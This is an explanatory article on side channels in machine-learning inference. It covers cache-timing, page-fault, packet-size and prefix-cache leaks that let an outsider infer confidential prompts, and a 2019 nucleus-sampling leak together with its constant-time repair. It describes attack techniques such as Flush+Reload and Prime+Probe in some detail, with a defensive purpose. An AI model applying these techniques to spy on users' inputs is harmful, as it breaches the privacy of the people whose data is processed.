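# Side channels in machine-learning inference: how code leaks confidential inputs and how to prevent it

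## How a model processes an input and what an outsider can observe

A side channel is an observable effect of a computation, such as its duration or memory use, that reveals data the designer did not mean it to output. Machine-learning systems have many side channels. Inference, which means running a trained model on a new input, now handles medical questions, draft contracts, private photographs and company files. Even if an operator encrypts this data in transit and isolates the program that processes it, an outsider may still learn some of it from how long the program runs, which parts of memory it reads, how large its network packets are or how much power the machine draws. A *confidential input* is anything the user or operator wants to keep secret during inference, including the prompt, an image and records the system retrieves. The term also covers the response, since an answer often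 reveals the question.

How much a system leaks depends on what its code does differently for different inputs, and on who is in a position to notice.

### From prompt to reply

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number. A program called the tokenizer splits the text into tokens and looks up their numbers. In an example from *How does LLM inference work*, a handbook by the vendor Modular, GPT-5's tokenizer turns "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog." into ten tokens, nine words and a full stop, with the numbers 976, 4853, 19705, 68347, 65613, 1072, 290, 29082, 6446 and 13. "The" and "the" have different numbers because capitals and leading spaces are part of the token. The tokenizer finds each number by searching a vocabulary in memory. *TDXRay*, by Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, describes the usual method, a hash map. A formula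 turns the piece of text into the number of a short list, and the tokenizer checks that list entry by entry until it finds the right one, so it reads different places in memory for different text.

The ten numbers then enter the model. Its first component, the embedding table, holds one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary, and the model fetches the row for each token it receives. In the small model that *How vLLM Actually Works* examines, each row has 768 numbers, so a four-token prompt becomes a 4-by-768 matrix, and the fox sentence would become a 10-by-768 matrix. That model has 12 layers, each of which updates every token's row with information from the tokens before it. To do this, each layer computes two more sets of numbers per token, called keys and values, which the software stores so that it doesn't have to recompute them for the next word.

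After the last layer, the model scores every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. *De-Anonymizing Text by Fingerprinting Language Generation* (Sun, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2020) formally describes a language model as a map from a prefix (x₁, …, xₙ) to a probability distribution over the possible next words. A sampler then picks the next word using this distribution. Greedy sampling always takes the most probable word, while top-k sampling draws from the k most probable. Nucleus sampling draws from the largest group of top-ranked words whose probabilities add up to no more than a limit q, so the number of candidates varies with the text.

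The chosen token is added to the prefix and the model runs again. *Inside vLLM*, Gordic's guide to a widely used open-source engine for serving language models, separates two kinds of work. In *prefill*, the model processes all the tokens of the prompt and produces the first new token. In *decode*, it processes only the newest token and reuses the stored keys and values for the earlier ones. The loop runs until it reaches a special end token, a text the caller has specified or a length limit, so a long reply takes visibly longer than a short one.

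The detokenizer turns each new number back into text by looking it up in a decode table. *Detokenization Leaks* (Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues, 2026) explains that serving software usually does this immediately after each token, so that the user can watch the reply appear. With this method, called streaming, each token triggers one small lookup and often one small network message.

The tokenizer and detokenizer run on the CPU, the machine's general-purpose processor. The model's parameters, including the embedding table, are usually on the GPU, which does the heavy arithmetic, although some users with small GPUs keep a few layers on the CPU. In vLLM, the sampler belongs to the component that drives the GPU, but Sun and colleagues studied a version that ran on a CPU. According to the vLLM team, the CPU also handles scheduling, prepares images and streams responses. The team reports that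 these tasks had become a noticeable share of the total time, since a model with 8 billion parameters may need only about 5 milliseconds of GPU time per step. Which processor does the work matters for side channels because the best-understood attacks on memory accesses concern the CPU.

In an image classifier, the CPU decodes a JPG or PNG file into pixel values, then crops and rescales the image. The model's layers process the pixels once and produce one score per category, and the program returns the category with the highest score. Unlike a language model, a classifier has no tokenizer, no loop over words and no stream of partial answers, so an outsider has fewer things to measure. However, decoding the file can by itself leak information about the image.

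### A password check that stops too early

Suppose a program compares a typed password with the correct one, character by character, and stops at the first mismatch. A guess with a wrong first character fails after one comparison, while a guess with only the first three characters correct fails after four. The program rejects both, but the second rejection comes slightly later, and someone who can measure the difference can find the password one character at a time.

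*Hints for Computer System Design* (Lampson, 1983) describes a case from Tenex, an early operating system. Its password check compared characters in a loop that stopped at the first mismatch, and the system waited three seconds after every wrong password to discourage guessing. A user could place a guess in memory so that its first character was the last one on a page (a block of memory managed as a unit) and the following page did not exist. If the first character was wrong, the loop stopped and the system reported a bad password. If it was right, the loop tried to read the second character and the system reported the missing page instead. Tenex had 128 possible characters, so finding a password of length n one character at a time took 64n tries on average, while blind guessing would have taken 128ⁿ/2. For eight characters, that is 512 tries instead of roughly 3.6 × 10¹⁶. With the delays,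 512 tries took about 25 minutes.

Side channels became a field of research in 1996, when Kocher's *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* showed that small differences in running time could reveal entire cryptographic keys. The attack targets the computation of yˣ mod n, where x is the secret key. A simple program goes through the bits of x in order, squaring an intermediate result at each bit and performing an extra multiplication only if the bit is 1. The attacker knows many values of y and the total running time for each. After working out the first few bits, the attacker can calculate how long the next extra multiplication would take for each y and check whether the total times vary with it. If they do, the bit is probably 1. With 250 timings of a real cryptographic library on a 120 MHz Pentium, this kind of comparison distinguished right guesses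 from wrong ones in 2,168 of 2,450 trials.

Kocher listed the causes of timing differences: operations that a program skips to save time, branches, cache hits, and instructions such as division whose duration depends on the numbers involved. None of these is specific to cryptography. Random delays offer limited protection because the number of measurements an attacker needs grows only with the square of the noise. In Kocher's example, an attack that needs 1,000 timings when the natural variation is 10 milliseconds would need about 10 million after adding random delays with a standard deviation of 1 second. Kocher still thought this margin too small. Cryptographers came to prefer input-independent code, whose branches, memory addresses and instruction timings do not depend on confidential data.

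### Five observers

A *trace* is the sequence of observations that an outsider collects while the system processes one input. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a survey, sorts the known attacks on chatbots by the signal in the trace: response time, cache timing, and the length and timing of network packets. Sorting by observer is more useful for someone who has to protect a system, because which observers exist depends on how the system is deployed.

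| Observer | Position | What they can see | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network eavesdropper | Between the user and the service, for example an internet provider or café Wi-Fi | Size and time of each encrypted packet | Streaming of the reply |
| Another customer of the same service | Sends requests of their own | Response time of those requests | Work and storage that customers share |
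| Co-resident process | An ordinary program on the same machine, without special privileges | Traces of other programs in the processor cache | Tokenizer, detokenizer and anything else on the CPU |
| Host of a confidential virtual machine | Controls the computer on which the virtual machine runs | Which memory pages and cache lines the virtual machine uses | The same steps, with less noise |
| Someone with physical access | At the hardware, with instruments | Power use and electromagnetic emission | Potentially every step, on CPU or GPU |

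The eavesdropper needs the least access. *Whisper Leak* (2025) assumes an adversary who only records traffic and cannot decrypt it. Encryption hides a packet's contents but not its size or arrival time. When a service streams its reply, the sequence of packets roughly follows the sequence of tokens. *Whisper Leak* trains classifiers on these packet sequences to detect whether a conversation is about a chosen topic.

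Another customer sees only their own traffic, but their response times can still depend on other people's prompts. This can happen, for example, when the service keeps a prefix cache, which stores the keys and values for the start of one prompt and reuses them for any later prompt that starts the same way.

A co-resident process could be a desktop application or a plug-in for a code editor. Many people run models on their own computers to keep their data private, which removes the eavesdropper and the other customers but not the co-resident process. Running a model locally may even help an attacker who controls such a process. Weiss and colleagues note that Ollama, a popular program for running local models, by default accepts prompts from any process on the machine, so an attacker can send known texts and record the traces they produce.

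In a confidential virtual machine, the hardware encrypts memory so that the cloud operator cannot read it. Intel's version is TDX, AMD's is SEV-SNP and ARM's is CCA. The operator's software, called the host, still decides when the virtual machine runs and which physical memory it gets, and it shares caches with the virtual machine. Hornetz and colleagues point out that vendors typically exclude processor side channels from the threats they promise to stop, which leaves application developers to deal with them. A developer who moves inference code into a confidential virtual machine therefore protects the contents of memory, but must also defend against side-channel observation by the host, which has much more control over the machine than a co-resident process has.

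Physical access is the hardest position for an attacker to obtain, but some power attacks don't require it. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) lists, among other studies, CSI NN (2019), which used electromagnetic emissions to work out the architecture of neural networks, and PLATYPUS (2021), a power attack on x86 processors that runs entirely in software.

### Reading memory accesses through the cache

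Isolation between programs prevents one from reading another's data, but it does much less to hide which addresses the other program used. This is because both programs share a cache, a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. *Efficient Cache Attacks on AES, and Countermeasures* (Tromer, Osvik and Shamir, 2009) gives access times of about 0.3 nanoseconds for the nearest cache and 50 to 150 nanoseconds for main memory, a difference that a program can easily measure.

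Memory addresses can reveal confidential data when a program uses that data to choose which table entry to read. The fast version of the AES cipher that Tromer and colleagues attacked reads from tables of 256 four-byte entries. The processor loads memory into the cache in fixed blocks called cache lines, usually 64 bytes long, so one line holds 16 entries. An attacker who learns which line the program read can narrow the position in the table to 16 possibilities, which reveals four of its eight bits. In the first round, that position is a byte of the message combined with a byte of the key, so an attacker who also knows the message learns half of the key byte. A decode table has the same weakness because the program uses the token number as the position.

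Flush+Reload is the more precise of the two main processor-cache attacks. It requires memory that the attacker and victim share, which operating systems routinely provide by keeping one physical copy of a library when two programs use it. Neither program can alter this copy, but the attacker can remove a chosen line of it from the cache (flush), wait a moment, and then read the line and time the read (reload). A fast read means the victim used the line in the meantime. In *FLUSH+RELOAD*, Yarom and Falkner tested a desktop machine on which a read from the nearest cache took 44 clock cycles and nearly all reads from main memory took 270 to 290, so they set the threshold at 120. The flush clears the line from every level of the cache, including the last level, which all the processor's cores share, so the attacker can work from a different core. By watching a single decryption or signature,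 Yarom and Falkner recovered on average more than 96% of the bits of a secret key, even from a separate virtual machine.

The attacker misses the victim's read of the line if both read it at the same moment. Waiting longer makes such misses rarer but makes the timing of the detected reads less precise. Code inside a loop is easy to catch because each repetition gives the attacker another chance. According to lecture slides from TU Graz (2025), the attack also requires shared memory and the processor's flush instruction, which JavaScript on a web page does not offer.

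Prime+Probe does not need shared memory. Each address can occupy only a few places in the cache, which together form a set. The attacker fills a set with their own data (prime), lets the victim run, and then reads that data again (probe). A slow read means that the victim used an address in the same set and displaced some of the attacker's data. Tromer and colleagues used this to extract the full key of an encrypted Linux disk after 800 writes, with 65 milliseconds of measurement and 3 seconds of analysis. Because the attacker times only their own reads, adding random delays to the victim's operation or padding it to a fixed duration does little to prevent the attack.

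Prime+Probe measurements are ambiguous because many addresses belong to the same cache set and any other activity on the machine disturbs the measurement. Weiss and colleagues therefore combine Prime+Probe with Flush+Reload. The decode table is private to the victim, so Flush+Reload cannot target it, but the library code that reads the table is shared. They use Flush+Reload on the code to detect when the program decodes a token, and Prime+Probe at that moment to get evidence about which entry it read.

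An operating system or a cloud host can observe memory more cleanly through page faults. The system manages memory in pages, commonly of 4 kilobytes, and can withdraw a program's permission to use a page. When the program next touches that page, the processor stops it and hands control to the operating system, which notes the page number, restores the permission and lets the program continue. The Tenex trick used the same signal. Xu, Cui and Peinado's *Controlled-Channel Attacks* gives the example of a function that calls one routine to greet men and another to greet women. If the routines are on different pages, the next fault reveals the user's sex. When two routines share a page, the order of the preceding faults often distinguishes them, and a sequence of two or three pages is usually enough.

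This channel has almost no noise, so observing one run of the program can be enough. Xu and colleagues recovered complete text documents from a font renderer and a spell checker, and outlines of pictures from a common JPEG decoder, all on systems designed to protect programs from the operating system. Suppressing the faults does not close the channel, because an operating system can also detect page accesses from other side effects of address translation, as *Telling Your Secrets without Page Faults* demonstrates.

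Intel TDX prevents the host from directly controlling the tables that govern a confidential virtual machine's pages. Hornetz and colleagues found that the host can still trace which pages the virtual machine uses, because an interface meant for ordinary memory management lets it block a page and learn when the virtual machine tries to use it. They also checked the cache each time a blocked page stopped the virtual machine, which narrowed every observation from a 4-kilobyte page to a single 64-byte line.

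## Why machine-learning code is rarely treated as security-sensitive

In 2020, Sun and colleagues showed that a popular text-generation routine leaked what people typed, and they presented the flaw as one case of a general problem. They wrote that components of machine-learning systems were "not (yet) perceived as security hotspots" and that developers had not adopted habits such as keeping a program's execution path independent of confidential inputs. Consistent with this, they had to find the responsible engineers at Hugging Face, the company whose library contained the routine, through a contact there and the public log of code changes. They also sent a message to the company's Facebook page.

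Six years later, the claim is partly out of date. In May 2025, a timing leak in vLLM entered the public catalogue of software flaws as CVE's *vLLM’s Chunk-Based Prefix Caching Vulnerable to Potential Timing Side-Channel* (2025). In versions before 0.9.0, a match in the prefix cache made the first word of the reply arrive sooner, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-46570* (2025). The flaw's category in the catalogue, "observable timing discrepancy", would also fit the password check that stops too early. The chip maker NVIDIA now warns developers about the same effect.

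The vLLM flaw received a low severity score, 2.6 out of 10, because the scorers judged the attack difficult and the loss of confidentiality small. That may be fair for a single installation, but such scores don't rise when more services run the program or when the prompts are medical.

The lookups that turn text into tokens and back have had less attention. In 2026, Hornetz and colleagues and Weiss and colleagues still found text-dependent memory accesses in these lookups. Engineers now recognise a side channel when one customer of a server can measure another's requests, but they are much less likely to look for one in the ordinary code that handles text on the CPU. The 2020 claim still seems right for that code.

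### Speed, inherited code and a different idea of an attack

Operators judge inference software by how quickly it answers and how many users one GPU can serve. Programmers often make software faster by having it skip work whenever the input allows, and an observer can measure the work it skips. Prefix caching works this way. NVIDIA describes a travel assistant whose instructions take up the first 30 tokens of every query, so the server can process them once and reuse the result for everyone. An operator could stop the leak by giving each user a separate cache, but would lose much of the benefit. Doudali (2026) tested a compromise that isolates users selectively and measured, at best, 70% more cache reuse and 30% lower latency than with every user isolated. A team that competes on speed would therefore hesitate to isolate everyone.

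Much of the code also comes from fields in which the inputs were not secret. Machine-learning frameworks rely on general-purpose routines for sorting, searching and arithmetic. The tokenizer's hash map is fast and, by ordinary standards, a sensible choice, but its author could not know whether it would store weather readings or a patient's message. The developer who calls it sees one line of Python and none of the branches and memory reads underneath.

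Researchers who did study the security of machine learning mostly focused on another kind of attack, the *adversarial example*, which is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that the model gets it wrong. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) observed that the vast majority of this work examined standalone models, typically image classifiers, and attackers who could make only small changes to the pixels. The team had been given full access to deployed systems with millions of users, and found that vulnerabilities there often came from the conventional program logic that combined the outputs of several models. They studied manipulated outputs rather than leaked inputs, but I think their diagnosis applies to both, because someone who studies a model as a mathematical function has no reason to ask how long it takes to run.

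Industry saw the threats in a similar way. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations, most of them in sensitive fields such as healthcare, finance and government. The interviewers listed eleven attacks and asked which would hurt the organisation most. Ten organisations chose data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data. The list also included theft of the model and recovery of its training data, but not leakage of a user's input during inference. The closest entry was "exploit software dependencies", which nobody chose. Yet these organisations cared most about attacks that could breach privacy, and one bank wanted to protect client and employee information but had no plan for this.

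They also had little guidance. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 lacked the tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Languages such as C, Java and Python had well-defined rules for secure coding, but among machine-learning frameworks, only Google's TensorFlow had consolidated advice even on traditional software attacks. The interviews left out start-ups and took place before chatbots became common, so they are better evidence of how these habits formed than of current practice.

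Siva Kumar and colleagues describe how Microsoft's habits changed after the Code Red worm exploited a one-line error in the company's web server in 2001. Microsoft stopped developing new software for two months while security experts and developers fixed known flaws together. This work led to a secure development process, which was followed by a 45% fall in reported vulnerabilities between Windows XP and Windows Vista. The side-channel attacks on inference described so far are laboratory demonstrations, so they give managers much less reason to stop work than Code Red did.

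Experience in cryptography suggests that awareness alone might not be enough to make developers protect their code. *"They're not that hard to mitigate"* (Jancar et al., 2022) surveyed 44 developers of 27 open-source cryptographic libraries. The developers knew about timing attacks and how serious they could be, but often put other work first because they expected protection to take a lot of time and effort. Cryptographers have known about these attacks since Kocher's 1996 paper. A machine-learning engineer who first hears of them today has the same competing demands, less security training and usually far more code to check.

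### Whose job it is

Most organisations that use machine learning did not write the code that processes their inputs. Of the 28 that Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed, 16 built on frameworks, 10 bought machine learning as a service and 2 built their systems from scratch. Many security analysts assumed that frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow had already withstood serious testing because large companies published them. One respondent who bought machine learning as a service expected the provider to handle robustness.

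Machine-learning frameworks' own documents often leave security work to the developers who use them. PyTorch's *Reporting Security Issues*, for version 1.13.1, had seven lines on how to report a flaw. By version 2.6.0, PyTorch's *Security Policy* had 87 lines, with headings on untrusted models, untrusted inputs, data privacy and distributed features. The *Security Policy* of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on one's own computer, also has headings on the first three topics. These topics mainly concern what enters the system and where the data goes. A developer could follow such advice carefully and still call a routine whose memory accesses depend on the prompt.

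The policy for TorchServe, a tool for serving PyTorch models, comes closer to addressing side channels. In it, PyTorch lists hardware attacks among the main concerns when several models share memory, and tells operators that keeping the models away from each other's data is "your responsibility". Similarly, vLLM's *Security* makes operators responsible for putting the machines on an isolated network when vLLM runs across several of them, because the traffic between them, including transfers of the stored keys and values, is insecure by default.

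vLLM's protection against the prefix-cache leak also depends on someone else. The change that dr75 (2025) proposed adds an optional field to each request, called a cache salt. Only requests with the same salt can share stored work, so an application that gives each customer a different salt keeps them apart. If the application's developer doesn't know about the field, nothing changes. There is a reasonable case for leaving this to the application, because vLLM cannot tell whether two requests come from colleagues who may share a cache or from strangers. But the people who understand the leak are then not the people who have to act on it.

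Hardware vendors also leave application developers to defend against processor side channels. Hornetz and colleagues cite Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP as examples. Intel has still made such attacks somewhat harder, for instance by defending against single-stepping, in which the host interrupts a virtual machine after every instruction to watch it more closely.

Intel took the same position on SGX, its earlier technology for protecting a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. The position was easier to defend then because, as Hornetz and colleagues note, early systems of this kind mainly protected cryptographic operations and copyright controls. A cryptographic routine is short, and its author has probably heard of input-independent code. A confidential virtual machine can hold an operating system, a serving engine, a tokenizer and a dozen libraries, and perhaps none of their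 authors expected a hostile host. The vendors' rule has stayed much the same, but the software it applies to has become far harder to check. Developers also lack practical, general-purpose tools for checking it, according to Hornetz and colleagues.

### The case for fixing other leaks first

A developer who accepts all of this may still have good reasons to work on something else. Many side-channel attacks require access to the victim's machine. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, the attacker's process ran on the same processor core as the victim's, and the attacker also needed access to the victim's language-model software. On an ordinary desktop, malicious software with that much access can often read files or record the screen, which is much simpler than timing a cache. Side channels matter more under strict sandboxing, where a confined process may have no other way to get the data.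 Even so, an analyst told Siva Kumar and colleagues that phishing and malware were the main threat and that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic", which is an understandable view. Evtimov and colleagues likewise concluded that unsophisticated attacks were more probable than the ones researchers preferred to study.

Recent measurements of AI services support this view. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 AI endpoints exposed on the internet, only 2% of which had an HTTP authentication gate. Attackers don't need a cache attack against a server that responds to requests from anyone.

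Chat websites also leak conversations without any attack. Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (*Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026) tested 42 chat platforms in May 2026, 25 for general use and 17 for education, health or legal questions. They typed the same kinds of prompt into each platform and searched the browser's outgoing traffic for the text. Twenty-one platforms sent the conversation's title to third-party trackers (scripts that other companies supply for advertising and analytics), and nine sent the prompt word for word.

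Conversation titles leak because trackers routinely read the titles of web pages. On a news site, the title is a headline. A chat platform gives every conversation its own page, with a title that summarises the user's question, so the same script collects the summary. Of the 13 general-purpose platforms that leaked titles, 11 also sent the user's email address to a tracker, and on 8 of them a single company received both the address and the conversation. AI Lawyer, a legal assistant, sent the title and the address to Meta and ByteDance in the same request. Some health platforms passed on prompts about anxiety and trouble sleeping.

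Bekos and colleagues used free accounts in a web browser, kept the default settings and accepted all cookies, so their results don't cover mobile apps or business contracts. Practices also differ between companies. *Tracking Conversations* (2026), a study of 20 chatbots, found that Gemini, Meta AI and Duck.ai contacted no third parties. This offers less reassurance about Gemini and Meta AI, because Google and Meta run the advertising businesses that received the most conversation data from other platforms in Bekos and colleagues' measurements.

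Thieves also want prompts. In November 2026 the security firm Dragos published an experiment in which it planted traceable fake secrets in about two million prompts. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reported breaches at three AI providers and found that providers had ignored settings against data retention. *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (KBY Technologies) describes the method. Many of the planted secrets were working access keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts. Each key appeared in only one prompt, so any attempt to use it meant someone had read that prompt, and Dragos could trace which provider had handled it.

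In the largest breach, attackers took every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. These requests contained a couple of hundred keys. Some of the keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so Dragos infers that the attackers were copying requests as they arrived. In the two other breaches, some of the stolen requests carried a setting meant to prevent storage. Dragos also found people who sold cheap access to models on an open marketplace and logged their customers' prompts. One seller took passwords from two prompts and tried them by hand.

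Dragos sells security products and has not named the providers, so outsiders cannot fully check the account. But the method is hard to fault, because a stranger has few innocent ways to get a key that exists in only one prompt. These thefts also yield the complete, usable text, which is far more than a noisy cache trace reveals. For the operator of an ordinary chat website, removing trackers, requiring authentication and choosing providers carefully will protect more users per hour of work than rewriting a tokenizer.

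### Where side channels matter more

This ranking depends on the cruder leaks being open, and an operator can close many of them quickly. Before Bekos and colleagues could run their follow-up test, ChatGPT and Grok had both removed the trackers the researchers had observed. A company that runs a model on its own computers has no web trackers and no outside provider from which its data could be stolen. If users encrypt their prompts so that only a confidential virtual machine can decrypt them, an attacker who copies requests on arrival gets only ciphertext. As these other routes close, side channels remain and make up a larger share of the risk.

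Customers of confidential computing pay for protection from the cloud operator, who has the best view of the memory accesses. Hornetz and colleagues list several companies that have built or are exploring such systems for AI, including Google, Microsoft's Azure, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, which uses the technology to process WhatsApp messages with AI. They also showed that a host could recover much of a prompt from a single trace of the tokenizer's memory accesses while the memory itself stayed encrypted. A customer told that the operator cannot read the data would have to study the threat model to learn about this exception. The objection that an attacker must first gain access to the machine is weak here, because the host already has it.

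The other reason to take these leaks seriously is that models share code. Sun and colleagues point out that each building block of a model, such as a sampling method, typically has a few popular implementations that developers use in many different models. A leaky routine in a common library can therefore affect products as unrelated as a medical assistant, a code editor and a private chatbot, whereas a tracker leaks conversations from the website that installed it. Few of these products' developers are likely to inspect the routine, for the reasons found in the 2020 interviews. The library's maintainers can fix it once for everyone, but each product stays vulnerable until its developers install the new version.

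## A first case: the sampling loop that revealed typed text

The July 2019 version of Hugging Face's text-generation library leaked information about what people typed. While the library suggested words to someone typing, another program on the same machine could estimate how many words the model ruled out at each step. Sun and colleagues showed that these counts, collected over about two thousand words, could later identify the typist as the author of anonymous posts. Earlier attacks on the inputs of neural networks needed physical probes or revealed only roughly what kind of input it was. The team also replaced the faulty line of code and measured the overhead of the fix.

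### Nucleus sampling with five words

If a program draws the next word from all the words a model knows, it sometimes picks a very improbable one, and the text soon turns to gibberish. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p sampling, prevents this by discarding the least probable words first. Suppose a model knows only five words that could follow "I went to the", and the limit is 0.9:

| Word | Probability | Running total | In the nucleus? |
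|---|---|---|---|
| shop | 0.35 | 0.35 | yes |
| park | 0.25 | 0.60 | yes |
| beach | 0.20 | 0.80 | yes |
| doctor | 0.15 | 0.95 | no |
| moon | 0.05 | 1.00 | no |

The nucleus contains three words. The sampler sets the scores of "doctor" and "moon" to minus infinity, which makes their probability zero, and draws from the other three. After "Once upon a", the same model might give "time" a probability of 0.85 and the next most likely word 0.08. The running total passes 0.9 at the second word, so the nucleus contains only "time" and the sampler removes four words. The size of the nucleus therefore depends on how concentrated the probabilities are, which depends on everything typed so far.

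Definitions of the nucleus differ by one word, but the leak is the same under both. Sun and colleagues stop before the total passes the limit, while *Qrita* (Park, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) includes the word that takes it past the limit, here "doctor". Software usually includes that word too, because otherwise the nucleus would be empty when one word had a probability of 0.95.

### A loop hidden in an assignment

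An early form of the function appears in *Sample the next token from a probability distribution*, a code sample published by the Hugging Face developer thomwolf. It sorts the scores, computes the running totals, lists the tokens beyond the limit, and sets all their scores to minus infinity in a single assignment. The Python code contains no visible loop, but PyTorch's compiled library carries out the assignment with a loop that runs once for each listed token.

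In the five-word example, the loop runs twice after "I went to the" and four times after "Once upon a". GPT-2, which Sun and colleagues used, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so its loop can run tens of thousands of times per word. Anyone who can count the repetitions can subtract that number from the vocabulary size to get the size of the nucleus.

Auto-completion makes the leak worse because the assistant runs the model after each word the user types. The sampler therefore produces one nucleus size for every word of the user's own text, even if the user ignores every suggestion.

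The attacker's program used Flush+Reload to watch one instruction inside the loop, which was possible because every program on the machine could read PyTorch's library file. Each measurement took about a hundred times as long as one pass of the loop, so the program caught only about 1.1% of the passes. That fraction was consistent, so multiplying the program's count by 91 gave a usable estimate of the total. Gaps between bursts of activity showed where the work for one word ended and the next began.

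The attacker stores each series of sizes with an identifier, such as the machine's IP address, and waits for anonymous posts to appear. For each post, the attacker runs the same model on the text, computes the sizes it should have produced and looks for a stored series that matches. Because the attacker does not decode text from the sizes, the attack can only confirm a text that the attacker already has.

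### Why the sizes identify a text

Sun and colleagues compare two texts of N words by their Euclidean distance. If text X has nucleus sizes x₁, …, x_N and text Y has sizes y₁, …, y_N, the distance between them is

D(X, Y) = √((x₁ − y₁)² + … + (x_N − y_N)²).

A text whose nucleus sizes hardly vary makes a poor fingerprint, so the attack uses only texts whose sizes have a standard deviation above 1,450 tokens. In six Reddit forums, between 41.6% and 77.6% of the long sequences the team built from users' posts met this threshold. The share tended to be higher in forums with shorter posts. The team attributes this to the model starting each post with no context, which makes its first nuclei very large, so someone who writes many short posts produces many large nuclei.

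The *uniqueness radius* U(N) is a distance that separates a sufficiently variable text from every unrelated text of the same length. The definition excludes pairs that share the same 50 words at the same position, since one was probably copied from the other. To estimate U(N), the team computed distances between texts in the forum with the least variable writing. For 500 texts of 2,700 words, the most common distance was around 105,000. The team then fitted a log-normal curve to the distances and chose U(N) so that, according to the curve, the probability of an unrelated pair being closer than U(N) is 10⁻¹⁸.

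The *measurement error* d(N) is an upper limit on how far a trace can lie from the true sizes of the text that produced it. The team recorded 1,566 traces, discarded the noisiest 6%, fitted a normal curve to the remaining errors and set d(N) ten standard deviations above the mean. An attacker can recognise a noisy trace without knowing the text, because the loop's running time normally rises in proportion to the number of passes.

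These two numbers determine when the attacker should declare a match. Suppose a trace t came from text Y, and the attacker compares it with an unrelated text X. By the triangle inequality, going from X to Y by way of t cannot be shorter than going directly, so

D(X, t) ≥ D(X, Y) − D(Y, t) > U(N) − d(N).

If both bounds hold, any trace closer to X than U(N) − d(N) must belong to X or a near copy. For 2,700 words, the published figures imply a radius U(N) of 73,411. Subtracting the error d(N) of 41,551 gives a threshold of 31,860.

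Longer texts are easier to match because each extra word adds more, on average, to U(N), the difference between two texts, than to d(N), the error in measuring one of them. Sun and colleagues expect any side channel with this property, even a noisier one, to work if the text is long enough.

### What the attack recovered

The victim in the experiments was an auto-completion program that used the smallest version of GPT-2 with a limit of 0.9. With 1,900 words or more, the attacker matched over 99% of the usable traces to the right text. The share was still above 93% when the discarded noisy traces were counted as failures.

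The team then tried the attack on forum posts from Silk Road, an online black market whose users had reason to hide their identity. An archive of the forum contained 41 users who had written at least 2,700 words. The researchers joined each user's posts in order and simulated typing them while the attacker's program ran in a sandbox, which by default still let it read PyTorch's library. Only 18 of them had sufficiently variable text, but the attack matched all 18. Their measurement errors ranged from about 20,900 to 25,600, well below the threshold of 31,860.

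Messages in the Ubuntu Chat archive averaged only 9.5 words, and the 200 most active users all had sufficiently variable text. The team dropped two users for technical reasons and lost 12 to noise. The attack identified 185 of the remaining 186, which is 93.4% of the 198 users it could have identified.

### How much the experiments establish

Sun and colleagues state that their method produces no false positives, but this claim depends on extrapolating two fitted curves far beyond the data. Five hundred texts form at most 124,750 pairs, and the pairs are not independent because each text appears in many of them. So few measurements cannot confirm a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. The team also acknowledges that the normal curve fits the measurement errors imperfectly. A few errors lay several standard deviations from the mean, where a normal distribution would have almost none, although all stayed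 far below d(N).

The exact false-match rate matters because an attacker might compare a trace with a huge number of posts. A rate of one in a million would still produce about 1,000 false matches per billion posts. The smallest distances between texts stayed consistent across larger datasets and different forums, and the case studies produced no false matches. A match would therefore be strong evidence of authorship, but as a reviewer of the paper by Sun and colleagues pointed out, the fingerprint's uniqueness across all English text remains a conjecture.

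The amount of text needed is a more practical limit. The Silk Road users averaged about 51 words per post, so 1,900 words is roughly 38 posts. The attacker's program must be running while the user types all of them and must separate them from emails and anything else typed in between.

The simulated users also never corrected themselves. When a real user deletes or rewrites a phrase, the trace includes sizes for words that never appear in the published text. Sun and colleagues expect this to cause missed matches rather than false ones, but did not measure how many matches would be missed. Since most people edit as they write, the attack would probably identify fewer real users than the reported 93%.

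Reviewers also objected that the attacker must run exactly the same model as the victim. The team did not test the attack on a victim's model that had been trained further, for example on the user's own writing. Reviewers added that a user could defeat Flush+Reload by loading a private copy of PyTorch's library. Prime+Probe would still be possible, but the team did not show that Prime+Probe could count the loop's passes accurately enough.

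Another reviewer considered the danger limited because people can turn auto-completion off. This objection is weaker now that many products exist mainly to generate text. However, a chatbot samples only while it writes the reply, so its nucleus sizes correspond to the reply rather than the user's text. To test a guess, an attacker would need both the reply and the prompt that led to it.

### The repair, line by line

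The conference's reviewers debated whether the study by Sun and colleagues was new, since security researchers already knew both the attack and the defence. They accepted it because most machine-learning developers were unfamiliar with them, and they required the team to notify Hugging Face before publication.

The defence is indeed short. In the simplified code below, `score` holds the model's scores, `order` lists the tokens from most to least probable, and `total` holds the running totals. The original loop amounts to this:

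```
for each position i where total[i] > p:
    score[order[i]] = -infinity
```

The repaired version is:

```
for every position i in the vocabulary:
    z = float(total[i] > p) * MAXFLOAT * 2
    score[order[i]] = score[order[i]] - z
```

The new first line makes the loop run once for every token in the vocabulary, whatever the user typed. In the five-word example, it runs five times after both "I went to the" and "Once upon a", so counting the passes no longer reveals anything about the user's text.

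The second line replaces a decision with arithmetic. The comparison gives 1 for a token beyond the limit and 0 for a token in the nucleus. MAXFLOAT is the largest finite number the format can hold, so doubling it overflows to infinity, and z is infinity for a token the sampler should remove and 0 for a token it should keep. The order of multiplication matters because multiplying the comparison directly by infinity would give each token in the nucleus 0 × ∞, which the floating-point standard defines as "not a number", and this would corrupt the token's score.

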